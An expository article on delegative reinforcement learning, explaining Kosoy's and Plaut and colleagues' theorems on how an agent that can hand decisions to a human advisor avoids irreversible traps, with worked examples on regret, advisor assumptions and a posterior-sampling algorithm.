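# Delegative reinforcement learning and learning to avoid traps with an advisor's help

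## Irreversible mistakes, regret and asking for help

Delegative reinforcement learning is a way of building agents that can hand individual decisions to an advisor, usually a person, and learn from what the advisor does. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment it does not know, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. This method assumes that the agent can recover from its errors, but some errors are irreversible. A surgical robot, for example, cannot be allowed to learn which incisions are fatal by making them. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced delegation in 2017 as a way to prove that an agent with occasional access to an advisor can avoid fatal errors and still learn to act well. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved a related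 result under different assumptions, for environments with infinitely many states, in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

The work is mathematical, and most of it concerns idealised agents that nobody has built. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, an explainer of Kosoy's research programme, calls the approach "desiderata-first" because researchers first write down precise criteria that would make an algorithm safe, then look for algorithms that provably meet them. *New paper* (2019), MIRI's announcement of Kosoy's main article on the subject, says the aim is a deep understanding of learning systems that have a human in the loop and come with formal guarantees. It acknowledges that the models still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions.

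### Environments, policies and regret

The standard model of an environment in this field is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a reward function, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) uses MDPs with finitely many states and actions, and with rewards between 0 and 1 that depend only on the state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind assigns one action to each state, but a learning agent's policy must also take into account the history, which contains everything the agent has learned.

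An agent that acts forever would pile up an infinite sum of rewards, so theorists usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward n steps away counts γⁿ times its face value. Kosoy also multiplies the whole sum by 1 − γ:

U = (1 − γ) · (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

With this scaling, an agent that earns 1 on every step has a utility of 1. Rewards matter noticeably for roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, the effective horizon, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 10,000 at γ = 0.9999. Other authors drop the discount and add up rewards over a fixed number T of steps. Either convention works here, and "the long run" means that T grows without limit or that γ approaches 1.

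Regret is the expected reward of a reference policy minus the expected reward of the agent. In Kosoy's work the reference is the best possible policy for the true environment, so regret measures what the agent loses by not knowing which environment it is in. Since every learner loses something at first, the usual requirement is sublinear regret, which means that total regret may grow, but more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step goes to zero. If regret after T steps is √T, for example, it is 100 after 10,000 steps (1% of the maximum reward) and 1,000 after a million steps (0.1%). In Kosoy's scaled version, where utility always lies between 0 and 1, this requirement becomes that regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1. With linear regret, the agent keeps losing a fixed share of the reward however long it runs.

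Sublinear regret is not hard to achieve in simple environments. For example, there are well-established algorithms that guarantee it for multi-armed bandits, which are environments without states, like a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. These algorithms work because a bad pull affects only that pull's payout and leaves the same choices available afterward.

A trap is a state from which the agent can never recover the lost long-run reward, whatever it does next. Kosoy makes this precise using the value Q(s, a, γ), which is the most that any policy could earn from state s after taking action a there, with discount factor γ. As γ approaches 1, Q approaches a limit that ignores temporary losses, so a detour that wastes fifty steps doesn't lower it but wrecking a spacecraft does. An action is free of traps if its limit is as high as that of any other action in the same state. Even a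 small chance of permanent damage makes an action fail this test if the agent had a harmless alternative.

### Two environments and one first move

Kosoy's argument that traps prevent learning uses only two environments. In the a-safe world, the agent starts in state s₁ and stays there, earning 1 per step, as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves permanently to state s₂, where it earns 0 per step. The b-safe world is identical except that the two actions are swapped. The agent knows all of this except which world it is in.

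Before its first move, the agent has no evidence about which world it is in, so it must choose that move with the same probabilities in both. Let p be the probability that it picks a. It then falls into the trap on the first step with probability p in the b-safe world and 1 − p in the a-safe world. Falling in on the first step loses the reward of all T steps, so expected regret is at least pT in the b-safe world and at least (1 − p)T in the a-safe world. These lower bounds sum to T, so at least one is T/2 or more, which means regret is linear in at least one world. For example, an agent that always picks a first loses nothing in the a-safe world but all the reward in the b-safe world, while an agent that tosses a coin loses half the reward in each on average. Discounting does not change this result, since at least one of the two scaled regrets is γ/2 or more, which tends to one half as γ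 approaches 1.

The agent learns with certainty which world it is in after one action, and no learner could be faster. But in the bad case that action also does the damage, so the knowledge comes too late to help.

Plaut and colleagues call essentially the same situation the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. More generally, they say that an agent can neither neglect an action it has not yet tried nor risk taking it, because the action might lead to paradise or to disaster.

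### How the usual guarantees deal with traps

Many theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee sublinear regret, so each must exclude the two-world example. A common way is to divide time into episodes and return the agent to its starting state after each one. An agent that chooses wrongly in the two-world example then loses one episode and acts optimally in the rest. This guarantee is adequate for a board game or a simulator, but it does not cover an expensive machine or a patient on the operating table, which cannot be reset. According to Kosoy, the argument concerns tasks whose physical details no simulation captures reliably, so the agent cannot do all its dangerous learning in a simulator beforehand. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations that no laboratory prepared it for.

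Another way is to assume that the environment is "communicating", meaning that the agent can get from every state to every other. Then no trap exists, and the agent can make up for any mistake by acting well for long enough afterwards. The two-world example violates this assumption because s₂ has no exit. A theorem of this kind may be true and useful for the environments it covers, but it gives no reason to run the agent in an environment that might contain a trap, and an agent that relies on the assumption has no reason to be careful.

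A less obvious approach keeps the traps and changes the definition of regret. Regret usually compares the agent with a reference policy that starts in the same state and then follows its own path. One can instead compare them only on the states the agent visits, asking at each step how much better the reference policy would have done from there. Suppose the agent falls into s₂ on its first move. Every action in s₂ earns 0, so the reference policy could earn no more from there than the agent does, and regret stops growing. By this measure, an agent that goes straight into the trap counts as a success. Plaut and colleagues place "asymptotic optimality", which Lattimore and Hutter introduced in 2011, in the same family. Kosoy finds the same effect in some of the episodic literature where the state does not reset between episodes. There, the analyst compares the agent's policy in each episode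 with the best policy for that episode, taking everything the agent did in earlier episodes as given. A fatal step in the third episode therefore adds to regret in that episode but not in later ones.

Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for sublinear regret in this weak sense, over sufficiently general classes of environments, enter every trap they encounter because they explore at random. For example, an agent in the a-safe world might settle on a but still choose randomly between the two actions on one step in ten. It would then take the fatal action with probability 5% on each step, so its chance of surviving a hundred steps would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) make the same criticism of exploration methods in general, describing most of them as blind to the risk of actions.

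If none of this is acceptable, the agent needs information from outside its own experiments. Some researchers give it that information in advance. Plaut and colleagues mention work in which the agent knows from the start exactly which actions cause catastrophe, and work in which it starts with a fully safe policy and also gets periodic resets. Kosoy agrees that prior knowledge is unavoidable but thinks this is a less demanding assumption than it sounds, since for any task a person can do, somebody already has the knowledge. It is hard to transfer that knowledge to a machine, because what people know about danger is complex and partly intuitive, and few people could write it down as a formal specification. Recorded demonstrations avoid the need for a written specification, but García and Fernández note that a fixed set of them doesn't show the agent what to do in states they don't cover.

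### The Bayesian agent's dilemma

A Bayesian agent looks better placed than one that explores at random, because it can represent its uncertainty and weigh the risk of a trap before acting. It starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete description of a possible environment, and gives each a probability. These probabilities are its prior. After every observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The new probabilities are its posterior. If there are only two hypotheses, equally probable at first, and they gave the observation probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their posterior probabilities are also 0.8 and 0.2. Kosoy's 2019 theorem uses a uniform prior over a finite number N of hypotheses, each of which describes the advisor's behaviour as well as the environment.

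This procedure assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the hypotheses on the list. If it is missing, it has probability zero, and multiplying can't raise that. The agent may then become very sure of a wrong hypothesis because it fits better than the other wrong ones. Realizability is a strong assumption about the real world. Plaut and colleagues also object that computing the posterior is intractable without strong assumptions, such as Kosoy's finite list.

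Even if realizability holds, maximising expected reward does not guarantee low regret. In a variant of the example, action a keeps the agent where it is and earns a safe 0.6 per step, while b leads irreversibly either to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever or to one that gives 0 forever. An agent that assigns the good outcome a probability of 0.5 expects 0.5 per step from b, so it takes a. Both hypotheses predict the reward of 0.6, so the agent's beliefs don't change and it takes a on every later step too. If b leads to the good state, the agent loses 0.4 per step forever and never finds out. If the prior probability is instead 0.7, the agent takes b at once, and if b leads to the bad state, it loses 0.6 per step forever. Both agents maximise expected reward given their beliefs, yet each has linear regret in one of the two environments.

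The agents seem to have done the best that anyone could with the evidence they had, so perhaps regret is the wrong way to judge them. Their design can still be at fault, because doing b may not be the only way to learn about b. If someone nearby already knows where b leads, an agent that has no way to ask is badly designed, however well it calculates.

### Handing over a decision

In Kosoy's formal setting, the agent can delegate by taking a special action, written ⊥, instead of an ordinary one. The advisor then chooses an ordinary action, which affects the environment exactly as if the agent had chosen it, and the agent observes both the choice and the resulting state. In the setting of Plaut and colleagues, who call the advisor a "mentor", the advisor shows what they would do in the current state and the agent then acts for itself. Either arrangement makes the original two-world example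 easy. The agent delegates its first move, the advisor chooses a in the a-safe world or b in the b-safe world, and the agent copies that choice from then on. It delegates only once and loses nothing. This assumes that the advisor avoids traps, and Kosoy's theorem adds only the requirement that the advisor take an optimal action with at least some small probability.

Programs that learn from an advisor predate the theory of delegative reinforcement learning. García and Fernández trace the idea of a program that learns from outside advice to John McCarthy in 1959. The version closest to delegation comes from Jeffery Clouse. His 1996 dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, has the same title as the 1997 technical report that Kosoy credits with the setting and its name, "ask for help". As García and Fernández describe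 the method, a learner that asks for help performs the action its teacher would take, receives the reward, and updates its policy as if it had chosen the action itself. Clouse tried two rules for when to ask. Under the uniform rule, the learner spreads its requests evenly over training, at a percentage fixed in advance. Under the uncertainty rule, it asks when its estimates of the long-run value of the available actions are close together, on the assumption that it then doesn't know which to choose.

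Under the uncertainty rule, a learner asks for help when its estimates of the actions' values are close together. In a maze, this can make it ask when it doesn't need to. The squares are so well connected that a wrong turn adds only a few steps, so the true values are nearly equal and even a learner that knows the maze perfectly would keep asking. The opposite error matters more where there are traps, since a learner whose estimates are far apart but wrong does not ask at all. Later designs tied the request to novelty. García and Fernández's own algorithm stores the situations it has met and asks the teacher for help when the nearest stored one is too far from the present state, though they found that a sharp cut-off could bring in the teacher too late to prevent damage.

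These methods had no proofs that they keep the agent safe. Kosoy's 2017 post *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the delegation setting, says that the literature following Clouse had few theoretical results. The 2019 paper claims, to its author's knowledge, the first regret bound for an agent that uses outside help to avoid traps.

Plaut and colleagues set two objectives, which also run through Kosoy's work. The agent's regret should be sublinear, and the number of steps on which it delegates should grow more slowly than the total number of steps, so that the rate of delegation goes to zero. A bound on regret alone would not be enough, because an agent could match its advisor exactly by delegating every decision. An agent that never delegates faces the same problem as in the two-world example.

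The difficulty of meeting the regret requirement depends on the reference policy. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with the advisor, who may be mediocre, and run each from the same starting state, so the agent's regret includes everything it loses by falling into a trap. Kosoy compares the agent with the optimal policy, so the agent may have to outperform its advisor, and even constant delegation can fail. Kosoy's example is a bandit in which every action is safe and the advisor picks at random. The advisor sometimes picks the best action, but an agent that always defers to it loses a constant share of the reward unless all the actions have the same expected reward.

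Sublinear regret can also be too weak. If regret counts fatal errors, a total of √T is sublinear but still means a hundred fatal errors in ten thousand steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore require subconstant regret in a model where the agent's only task is to avoid catastrophe. This means that total regret over the whole run, not just the average per step, goes to zero as T grows. The agent must also ask for help less and less often, even though it may never see exactly the same state twice. It can do both only if advice about one state carries over to similar ones, an assumption they call local generalization.

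## What the advisor must be like

Every guarantee for an agent that asks for help depends on an assumption about the advisor. Kosoy's first theorem, from 2017, assumed an advisor who judges long-run consequences almost perfectly. Later versions require much less skill, but under the basic definition the advisor must still never make a fatal mistake.

### An advisor who alone knows the goal

In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the advisor knows the environment and the reward function. The agent knows neither and never sees a reward, so it must infer its goal by watching the advisor, hence "inverse" in the title. The environments are more general than MDPs because what happens next may depend on the whole history of actions and observations. The agent starts with a possibly infinite list of hypotheses, each describing an environment, a reward function and an advisor.

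The condition on the advisor limits how often the advisor may take bad actions. Let V be the most that any policy could earn from the present moment on, and Q(a) the most that any policy could earn after taking action a, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The loss from taking a is then V − Q(a). Let p(a) be the probability that the advisor takes a, and p* the probability of the advisor's most likely action. The advisor is β-rational if every action satisfies

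p(a) ≤ p* · e^(−β(V − Q(a)))

An optimal action has no loss, so it may be as likely as any other. An action with a loss must have a probability below p*, so the advisor's most likely action is always optimal. The number β sets how fast the probability must fall as the loss rises.

The theorem uses a discount factor of e^(−1/t), where t is the effective horizon. If β grows faster than t^(2/3), there is a policy for each t such that the agent's scaled regret, relative to the optimal policy for the true environment, goes to zero as t grows. The true environment and advisor must be on the agent's list. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) gives the rate as an unscaled total regret of order n^(2/3) over n steps. The proof yields this rate for a finite list when β grows in proportion to t, and slower convergence when β grows more slowly.

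Some ordinary advisors satisfy the condition. Suppose the reward depends only on the latest action and observation, and the advisor follows a softmax rule, which makes actions with higher expected next reward more likely but never rules any out. One step is about 1/t of the horizon, so a mistake that loses 0.5 reward on one step has a scaled loss of about 0.5/t. If the advisor's tendency to make that mistake doesn't change with t, its β is therefore proportional to t, which is more than the theorem requires.

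The condition is hard to meet when there are traps. In the discussion under the post, Kosoy gives an example with three actions. The first leads to a trap with zero reward forever, the second earns nothing but does no harm, and the third earns 1. At t = 1,000, t^(2/3) is 100. With β = 100, the advisor may take the trap action with a probability of at most e^(−100), or about 4 in 10^44, but the third action only has to be about 10% more likely than the second. Such an advisor almost never takes the trap action, but it chooses between the other two little better than a coin toss would, so on its own it might earn only about 0.52 per step. The agent can do much better. If it doesn't know which action is which, it delegates for a number of steps of order t^(2/3), notes which action the advisor takes most often, and takes that action from then on.

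A commenter on the post gives a calculation that explains why the exponent is 2/3. The agent acts for itself when, given its current beliefs, some action has an expected loss below a threshold, and delegates otherwise. If the threshold is (1/β) · t^(−1/x), acting alone for about t steps loses up to about (1/β) · t^(1−1/x). The agent delegates on about t^(2/x) steps and loses about 1/β on each because the advisor is imperfect, for a total of (1/β) · t^(2/x). A lower threshold reduces the first loss but raises the second. The two losses are equal at x = 3, where each is t^(2/3)/β, which goes to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

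The condition also implies that the advisor in effect knows the true environment. According to the post, this is unrealistic, but no guarantee of optimality can do without it, because in cases like the two-world example the agent can only learn the answer from someone who knows it. A corollary assumes instead that the advisor has beliefs about the environment and acts almost rationally given them, and that the agent's prior treats those beliefs as well calibrated. In the limit, the agent then does as well as the best possible policy, as judged by the advisor's beliefs. This is a reasonable aim for a designer who has no better source of information, but it doesn't protect against a danger that the advisor has misjudged.

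### When the agent can see the reward

An agent that never sees a reward can tell a good action from a merely harmless one only by how often the advisor takes it, so the first theorem requires the best action to be the advisor's most likely one. In the "merely sane advisor" post of October 2017, Kosoy removed this requirement by letting the agent observe the reward directly. The agent can then learn which harmless actions give the most reward, and it depends on the advisor mainly to learn which actions are harmless.

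The new advisor must avoid catastrophic actions and take a nearly optimal action with some positive probability. It may choose poorly most of the time, as long as those choices do no permanent damage.

In exchange, the theorem covers a narrower problem. All the hypotheses share the same reward function, so the agent no longer has to learn what its advisor wants. The environments are finite MDPs instead of arbitrary processes, though Kosoy expected the result to extend to a much larger class of environments, but not to all of them. The proven bound on total regret is also weaker, of order n^(3/4) instead of n^(2/3). Over a million steps, ignoring constant factors, that is about 31,600 units of lost reward instead of 10,000, or 3.2% of the maximum instead of 1%.

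"Nearly optimal" has an exact meaning here. When γ is close to 1, the value of an action can be written as a series:

Q(s, a, γ) = Q⁰ + Q¹ · (1 − γ) + smaller terms

Q⁰ is the limit value used to define traps, and actions with the highest Q⁰ are free of traps. Q¹ measures temporary gains and losses. For example, a detour that wastes 50 steps in an environment with a reward of 1 per step lowers Q¹ by 50. An action is nearly optimal if it has the highest Q⁰ and, among actions with that Q⁰, the highest Q¹. Nearly optimal actions can still differ slightly in value. If a one-off reward is available now or one step later, both options have the same Q⁰ and Q¹, but waiting loses a fraction 1 − γ of the reward.

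### The definition of ε-sanity

Kosoy's 2019 paper keeps this structure and states it for advisors whose choice depends only on the current state. Let υ(a | s) be the probability that the advisor takes action a in state s. Let A⁰(s) be the set of actions in s that are free of traps, and A*(s) the set of actions that are optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. For a number ε between 0 and 1, the advisor is ε-sane for an MDP if, in every state s:

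(i) every action with υ(a | s) > 0 belongs to A⁰(s);

(ii) some action in A*(s) has υ(a | s) > ε.

Clause (i), the safety condition, requires the probability of an avoidable fatal action to be exactly zero in every state, however unlikely the advisor is to reach it. In the a-safe world, for example, A⁰(s₁) contains only a, so a sane advisor must take a every time. The clause compares each action with the alternatives in the same state, so it allows unavoidable risk. If every treatment for a patient carries the same 10% chance of death, all of them pass. Every action also passes inside a trap where no action makes any difference.

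Clause (ii) requires little competence from the advisor. With ε = 0.01, the advisor can waste almost 99% of its steps. The clause is still necessary because the agent acts for itself only when it is confident that the advisor could take the same action. If the advisor never took the best action, the agent couldn't tell that it was safe. A smaller ε makes the best action harder to spot, and the 2019 bounds get worse in proportion to a power of 1/ε. The 2019 definition is slightly stricter on this point than the 2017 one, since A*(s) excludes actions that are only nearly optimal.

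The theorem requires every hypothesis on the agent's list to pair an environment with an advisor who is ε-sane for that environment. The agent therefore starts out certain that its advisor is ε-sane, and no observation can reduce that certainty.

Kosoy's bandit with an advisor who picks at random shows how weak clause (ii) is. Every action in a bandit is safe, so clause (i) holds automatically. With ten machines, the advisor picks the best one with probability 0.1, so clause (ii) holds for any ε below 0.1. Suppose nine machines pay 0.2 on average and one pays 0.9. Always delegating earns an average of 0.27 per step, which is 0.63 less than the best machine, however long the agent continues. To achieve low regret, the agent must outperform its advisor, which it can do by learning from the rewards it sees. The same advisor would be useless in the 2017 setting, where rewards are hidden, because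 random choices give no information about which machine is best.

### Why one slip can certify a fatal action

Before acting for itself, the 2019 agent checks whether, under every hypothesis it still takes seriously, the advisor might take the same action in the current state. If so, it counts the action as safe. Clause (i) makes this inference valid by requiring that the advisor never take a fatal action. But the test only checks whether the advisor's probability of taking the action is above zero, so one chance in a million counts as much as one in two.

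Suppose that in the two-world example the advisor takes the fatal action by mistake once in a million steps, and that the agent's hypotheses describe this correctly. Under both hypotheses, the advisor then has a positive probability of taking either action, so both actions pass the test before the advisor has done anything. The agent chooses a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and follows the best policy for it, so it takes the fatal action on its first move with probability one half.

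Having the hypotheses describe an advisor who never errs doesn't help. Suppose the wrong action in the example leads to the trap only 1% of the time, and the advisor in the a-safe world takes b once by mistake without harm. The a-safe hypothesis gave this choice a probability of zero, so the agent discards that hypothesis, becomes certain that it is in the b-safe world, and takes b on every step from then on. Nothing it sees before falling into the trap can restore the discarded hypothesis. It has about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred steps and a 0.7% chance of surviving five hundred.

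In April 2019, a commenter on the forum post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* asked whether the agent takes an action only after seeing a human take it in the same state, and suggested that all the safety guarantees came from this. Kosoy answered "Not quite", explaining that the agent only needs to be confident enough that the advisor could take the action, and that it can gain this confidence from observations in other states. Otherwise the regret bound would grow with the number of states instead of the number of hypotheses. Generalizing across states makes learning much faster, but an advisor's slip in one state can then make the agent trust a fatal action in another.

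The β-rational advisor of the first theorem doesn't cause this problem in the same way. Rearranging the condition shows that the loss from an action is at most (1/β) · ln(p*/p(a)). This limit is lower the more often the advisor takes the action, so the agent has good reason to trust frequent actions but learns little about how dangerous very rare ones are. The merely sane advisor can be far less competent, but the agent can no longer use an action's rarity as a warning.

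### An advisor who makes mistakes

In a comment on *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, someone Kosoy addresses as Tom raised a problem with β-rational advisors. Such an advisor has a positive probability of taking any action, including a fatal one. An agent that avoids traps by delegating to it will therefore fall into a trap with positive probability, so its regret should be linear, which seems to contradict the theorem.

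Kosoy replied that the argument assumes a single policy run over longer and longer periods. If that policy has a fixed probability p of entering a trap, its regret is indeed at least of order pt. The theorem instead uses a separate policy for each horizon t, and the advisor's behaviour also changes with t. The probability of entering a trap, p(t), goes to zero as t grows, so p(t) · t is sublinear. Because rewards are bounded, the agent can lose at most the whole scaled value of 1 in a trap, so it can accept a small risk of entering one.

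This resolves the contradiction, but only by assuming that the advisor gets more careful as the horizon gets longer. Tom drew the same conclusion and thought it made sense, but it is a lot to ask of a person. The agent delegates on about t^(2/3) steps, which is 100 for a horizon of a thousand steps and 10,000 for a horizon of a million. If an advisor makes a fatal mistake on one delegation in a thousand, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 10% over 100 delegations and more than 99.995% over 10,000. A person might take more care when more is at stake, but the theorem requires the probability of the worst mistakes to fall faster than e^(−t^(2/3)), and Kosoy's reply gives no reason to expect that of anyone.

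The theorem also requires the policy to be tuned to a horizon chosen in advance. Kosoy (2019) calls the policy "not anytime" because its settings depend on the discount factor. The bound therefore doesn't cover an agent that keeps the same settings as its horizon grows.

The reply doesn't work for a merely sane advisor, because the advisor's policy doesn't change with the horizon. The theorem avoids the objection because clause (i) rules out fatal errors. In the discussion under *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Kosoy mentions an extension that allows the advisor a small probability of losing long-run value. Kosoy also suggests that if an advisor loses long-run value only very slowly, any policy that stays statistically close to the advisor's should lose it slowly too. The agent would look for the best of these policies, which would keep its behaviour roughly "human like". Kosoy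 presents this as a direction for further work, without a theorem.

### Whether the 2017 result covers traps at all

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, questioned the merely sane advisor result in a comment under Kosoy's post. He had searched it for the word "ergodic", which he expected to find in a result of this kind. An ergodic MDP, as he uses the term, has no traps because the agent can always return to states it has left. He found a line in the proofs that assumes, without loss of generality, that every state is reachable from the starting state. He objected that this assumption might leave only one state, and said the result seemed to apply only to ergodic MDPs.

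Kosoy did not reply under the post, but the definitions provide an answer. An agent that can reach every state from the start may still be unable to return. In the two-world example, the agent can reach s₂ from s₁ but can't go back, so the assumption doesn't rule out the trap. It excludes only states that the agent could never enter, which can't affect its reward. The line also comes from an argument about corrupt states, where the reward or the advisor is no longer reliable, not from the proof of the main theorem. If the theorem covered only environments without traps, the requirement that the advisor avoid them would serve no purpose.

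In his other comment, Cohen quoted the post's claim that standard regret bounds apply only to episodic learning and added just two question marks. He had a point. Kosoy makes a more careful claim in the abstract of the 2019 paper, that most known regret bounds either are episodic or assume that there are no traps.

### Who could be a sane advisor

The most serious doubt is whether anyone could satisfy clause (i). A commenter on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* asked for the key assumptions and guessed at two: the environment is an MDP, and people can tell which actions would be catastrophic. Nobody answered. The second guess is stronger than the definition, which requires the advisor to avoid catastrophic actions but not to recognise them. A person might avoid them by keeping to familiar routines, without knowing which actions are dangerous. But that doesn't help much in unfamiliar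 situations, where there is no routine to follow.

Elsewhere in the same discussion, Kosoy suggests that in the real world most actions that look reasonable have no important irreversible consequences. If that is right, a sensible person comes close to satisfying clause (i) most of the time, but the exact theorem allows no exceptions. Kosoy also suggests defining the conditions by what the advisor believes about the environment instead of what is true. The agent would then be the best that its advisor could build, given what the advisor knows. Kosoy says this is difficult in the finite MDP setting but would be possible in one where the agent can't observe the full state.

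In another forum exchange, a commenter asked Kosoy why anyone should assume that such an advisor exists, since a good judge of the agent's actions might have to understand much of the agent's reasoning. Kosoy agreed that there was a problem, because a person who acts sanely when working alone may not do so when taking over from a machine halfway through a task, when the person can't tell from the machine's earlier steps what the plan was. Kosoy proposed that the advisor keep a diary of the reasoning behind each decision. The diary counts as part of the environment, and the agent learns to keep it in the same way, so that the advisor can always understand the plan when taking over.

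The commenter was not fully satisfied, and gave the example of an agent building a nuclear reactor with an advisor who doesn't understand reactors. Kosoy answered that such an advisor would not build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of how it works, so the agent wouldn't either. This works only if the advisor can tell a sound explanation from a faulty one. Kosoy hoped to turn the diary into a formal analysis but did not offer one in the exchange. The difficulty comes from the words "in every state" in the definition, which include states the advisor would never have reached alone. A capable agent is likely to create many of these.

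Sanity also rules out some tasks where people might most want an agent's help. Kosoy wrote in 2017 that the requirement is still unrealistic for humans, and that it makes the theory unsuitable for modelling the use of AI to prevent catastrophes, because it assumes an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe. If a capable agent could stop a coming disaster but its advisor could not, the advisor's best efforts would still lose long-run value that a better action would have saved. The advisor would then fail clause (i) even though it had done nothing reckless.

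## How the 2019 algorithm decides when to delegate

An ε-sane advisor never takes an avoidable fatal action and sometimes takes the best one. On each step, the algorithm in Kosoy's 2019 paper uses both facts to decide whether the agent should act or delegate. It modifies posterior sampling, an older method for exploring unknown environments, by adding a safety check before every action and a rule for discarding unlikely hypotheses. Kosoy designed the algorithm to prove a regret bound. It would be slow in practice because it goes through every hypothesis on each step.

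### Acting on one hypothesis at a time

The agent starts with N equally probable hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. The hypotheses share the same states, actions, starting state and reward function, so the agent is unsure only about where its actions lead and what its advisor would do. For each hypothesis, the algorithm fixes in advance one policy that would be optimal in the long run if that hypothesis were true. If a state has several optimal actions, the policy uses one that the advisor would take with probability above ε under that hypothesis.

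Posterior sampling determines which of these policies the agent follows. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, trace the idea to work from 1933 and credit Strens with bringing it to reinforcement learning, mainly as a heuristic. They prove a regret bound for it. In their version, the agent acts in episodes of fixed length. At the start of each episode, it picks a hypothesis at random, with each hypothesis's chance equal to the probability the agent currently assigns it, and follows that hypothesis's optimal policy until the episode ends. The agent therefore tries many policies while it is uncertain, and almost always follows the right one once it has nearly identified the true hypothesis.

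Xu, Dong and Van Roy (2022) remove the episodes in *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments*. Their agent draws a new hypothesis on each step with probability 1 − γ, which at γ = 0.99 means once every 100 steps on average. But they assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, except for some states that it will eventually leave for good. They call such environments the most general class of MDPs for which finite-time regret bounds are plausible. Their claim is reasonable for an agent that learns alone, given the two-world example, but Kosoy's agent has an advisor and doesn't need the assumption.

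Kosoy's agent draws a new hypothesis every T steps, and nothing resets between draws. A small T limits the time the agent spends on a wrong hypothesis. But a policy may need many steps to produce its benefits, and a new draw can make the agent abandon a plan partway through. Each such switch may cause a temporary loss, so T should not be too small either.

### The check before each action

Ordinary posterior sampling enters the trap half the time in the two-world example. Kosoy's algorithm also draws a hypothesis, but the agent takes the recommended action only if, under every hypothesis that still has positive probability, the advisor has some chance of taking it in the current state. Otherwise the agent delegates.

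The agent makes this check using only the N descriptions of the advisor on its list, without contacting the advisor. As long as the true hypothesis has not been ruled out, an action that passes under every remaining hypothesis passes under the true one, so the agent doesn't need to know which one is true.

An action fails the check if the advisor never takes it under at least one hypothesis, even if the action is harmless under all of them, because the check doesn't estimate how dangerous an action is. The agent therefore sometimes delegates when it could safely have acted itself.

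Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper in the Alignment Newsletter in 2019, asked Kosoy whether the method is safer than having a person review all the agent's actions, or just takes less effort. Kosoy answered that the current version is more or less the latter, with a conservative reviewer.

After each step, the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's choice. Because the reward function is known, the rewards add no evidence beyond the states.

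### A worked example

Suppose the agent has three actions and two hypotheses, H1 and H2, each with probability 0.5. In Kosoy's MDPs the reward depends on the state, so the reward shown for each action is the reward of the state it leads to.

| Action | Result under H1 | Result under H2 | Advisor's probability under H1 | Advisor's probability under H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | earns 1 | trap | 0.2 | 0 |
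| b | trap | earns 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| c | earns 0.5 | earns 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The agent begins by drawing one of the two hypotheses, and it delegates to the advisor in either case. If it draws H1, it proposes action a, which fails the check because the advisor never takes a under H2. If it draws H2, it proposes action b, which fails because the advisor never takes b under H1.

Most of the time, the advisor then takes c. This has probability 0.8 under both hypotheses, so both stay at 0.5 after the update and the agent delegates again. If the advisor takes a, the update multiplies H1 by 0.2 and H2 by 0, so H1 becomes certain. If the advisor takes b, H2 becomes certain. Each delegation has a 0.2 chance of showing which hypothesis is true, so the expected number of delegations is 1/0.2 = 5. The chance that 20 are not enough is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. On average, the advisor takes c four times before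 taking the best action, and each c loses 0.5 units of reward, so the delegations lose about 2 units in total.

The evidence may eliminate the hypothesis that the agent is currently following. Until the interval ends, the agent does not draw a new one but takes any action that passes the check under all the remaining hypotheses, and it delegates if no action passes. Suppose the agent drew H2 at the start of an interval and the advisor then takes a, which leaves only H1. Both a and c pass under H1, and the algorithm chooses between them without regard to reward. If the agent picks c, it loses 0.5 on each remaining step, or at most 4.5 in an interval of ten steps. At the start of the next interval it draws H1, and from then on it takes a.

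With more hypotheses, there may be no action that passes under all of them. In that case, whatever the advisor does is impossible under at least one remaining hypothesis, so delegating is certain to let the agent rule out at least one.

Action c passes the check from the start, so the agent could take it forever without risk and without asking anyone. It would then lose 0.5 on every step, so its regret would grow linearly even though it never makes a fatal mistake. Shah gives the extreme case of an agent that does nothing. If the best policy earns 2 per step and doing nothing earns 0, regret grows by 2 on every step.

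The algorithm avoids settling on c because it draws one hypothesis at a time and proposes the best action under that hypothesis. Averaged over H1 and H2, taking either a or b forever earns 0.5 per step, so an agent that compared only these averages would have no reason to prefer either to c. But c is not the best action under H1 or H2, so the algorithm never proposes it. As long as the proposed action might be fatal, the algorithm delegates to the advisor.

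### Discarding unlikely hypotheses

In the worked example, a single observation reduces a wrong hypothesis's probability to exactly zero. Evidence is usually weaker, and a wrong hypothesis can become very improbable without reaching zero. After every update, the algorithm therefore sets any probability below a threshold η to zero and rescales the rest. The threshold has to be below 1/N, because otherwise the agent would discard its whole list of hypotheses at the start.

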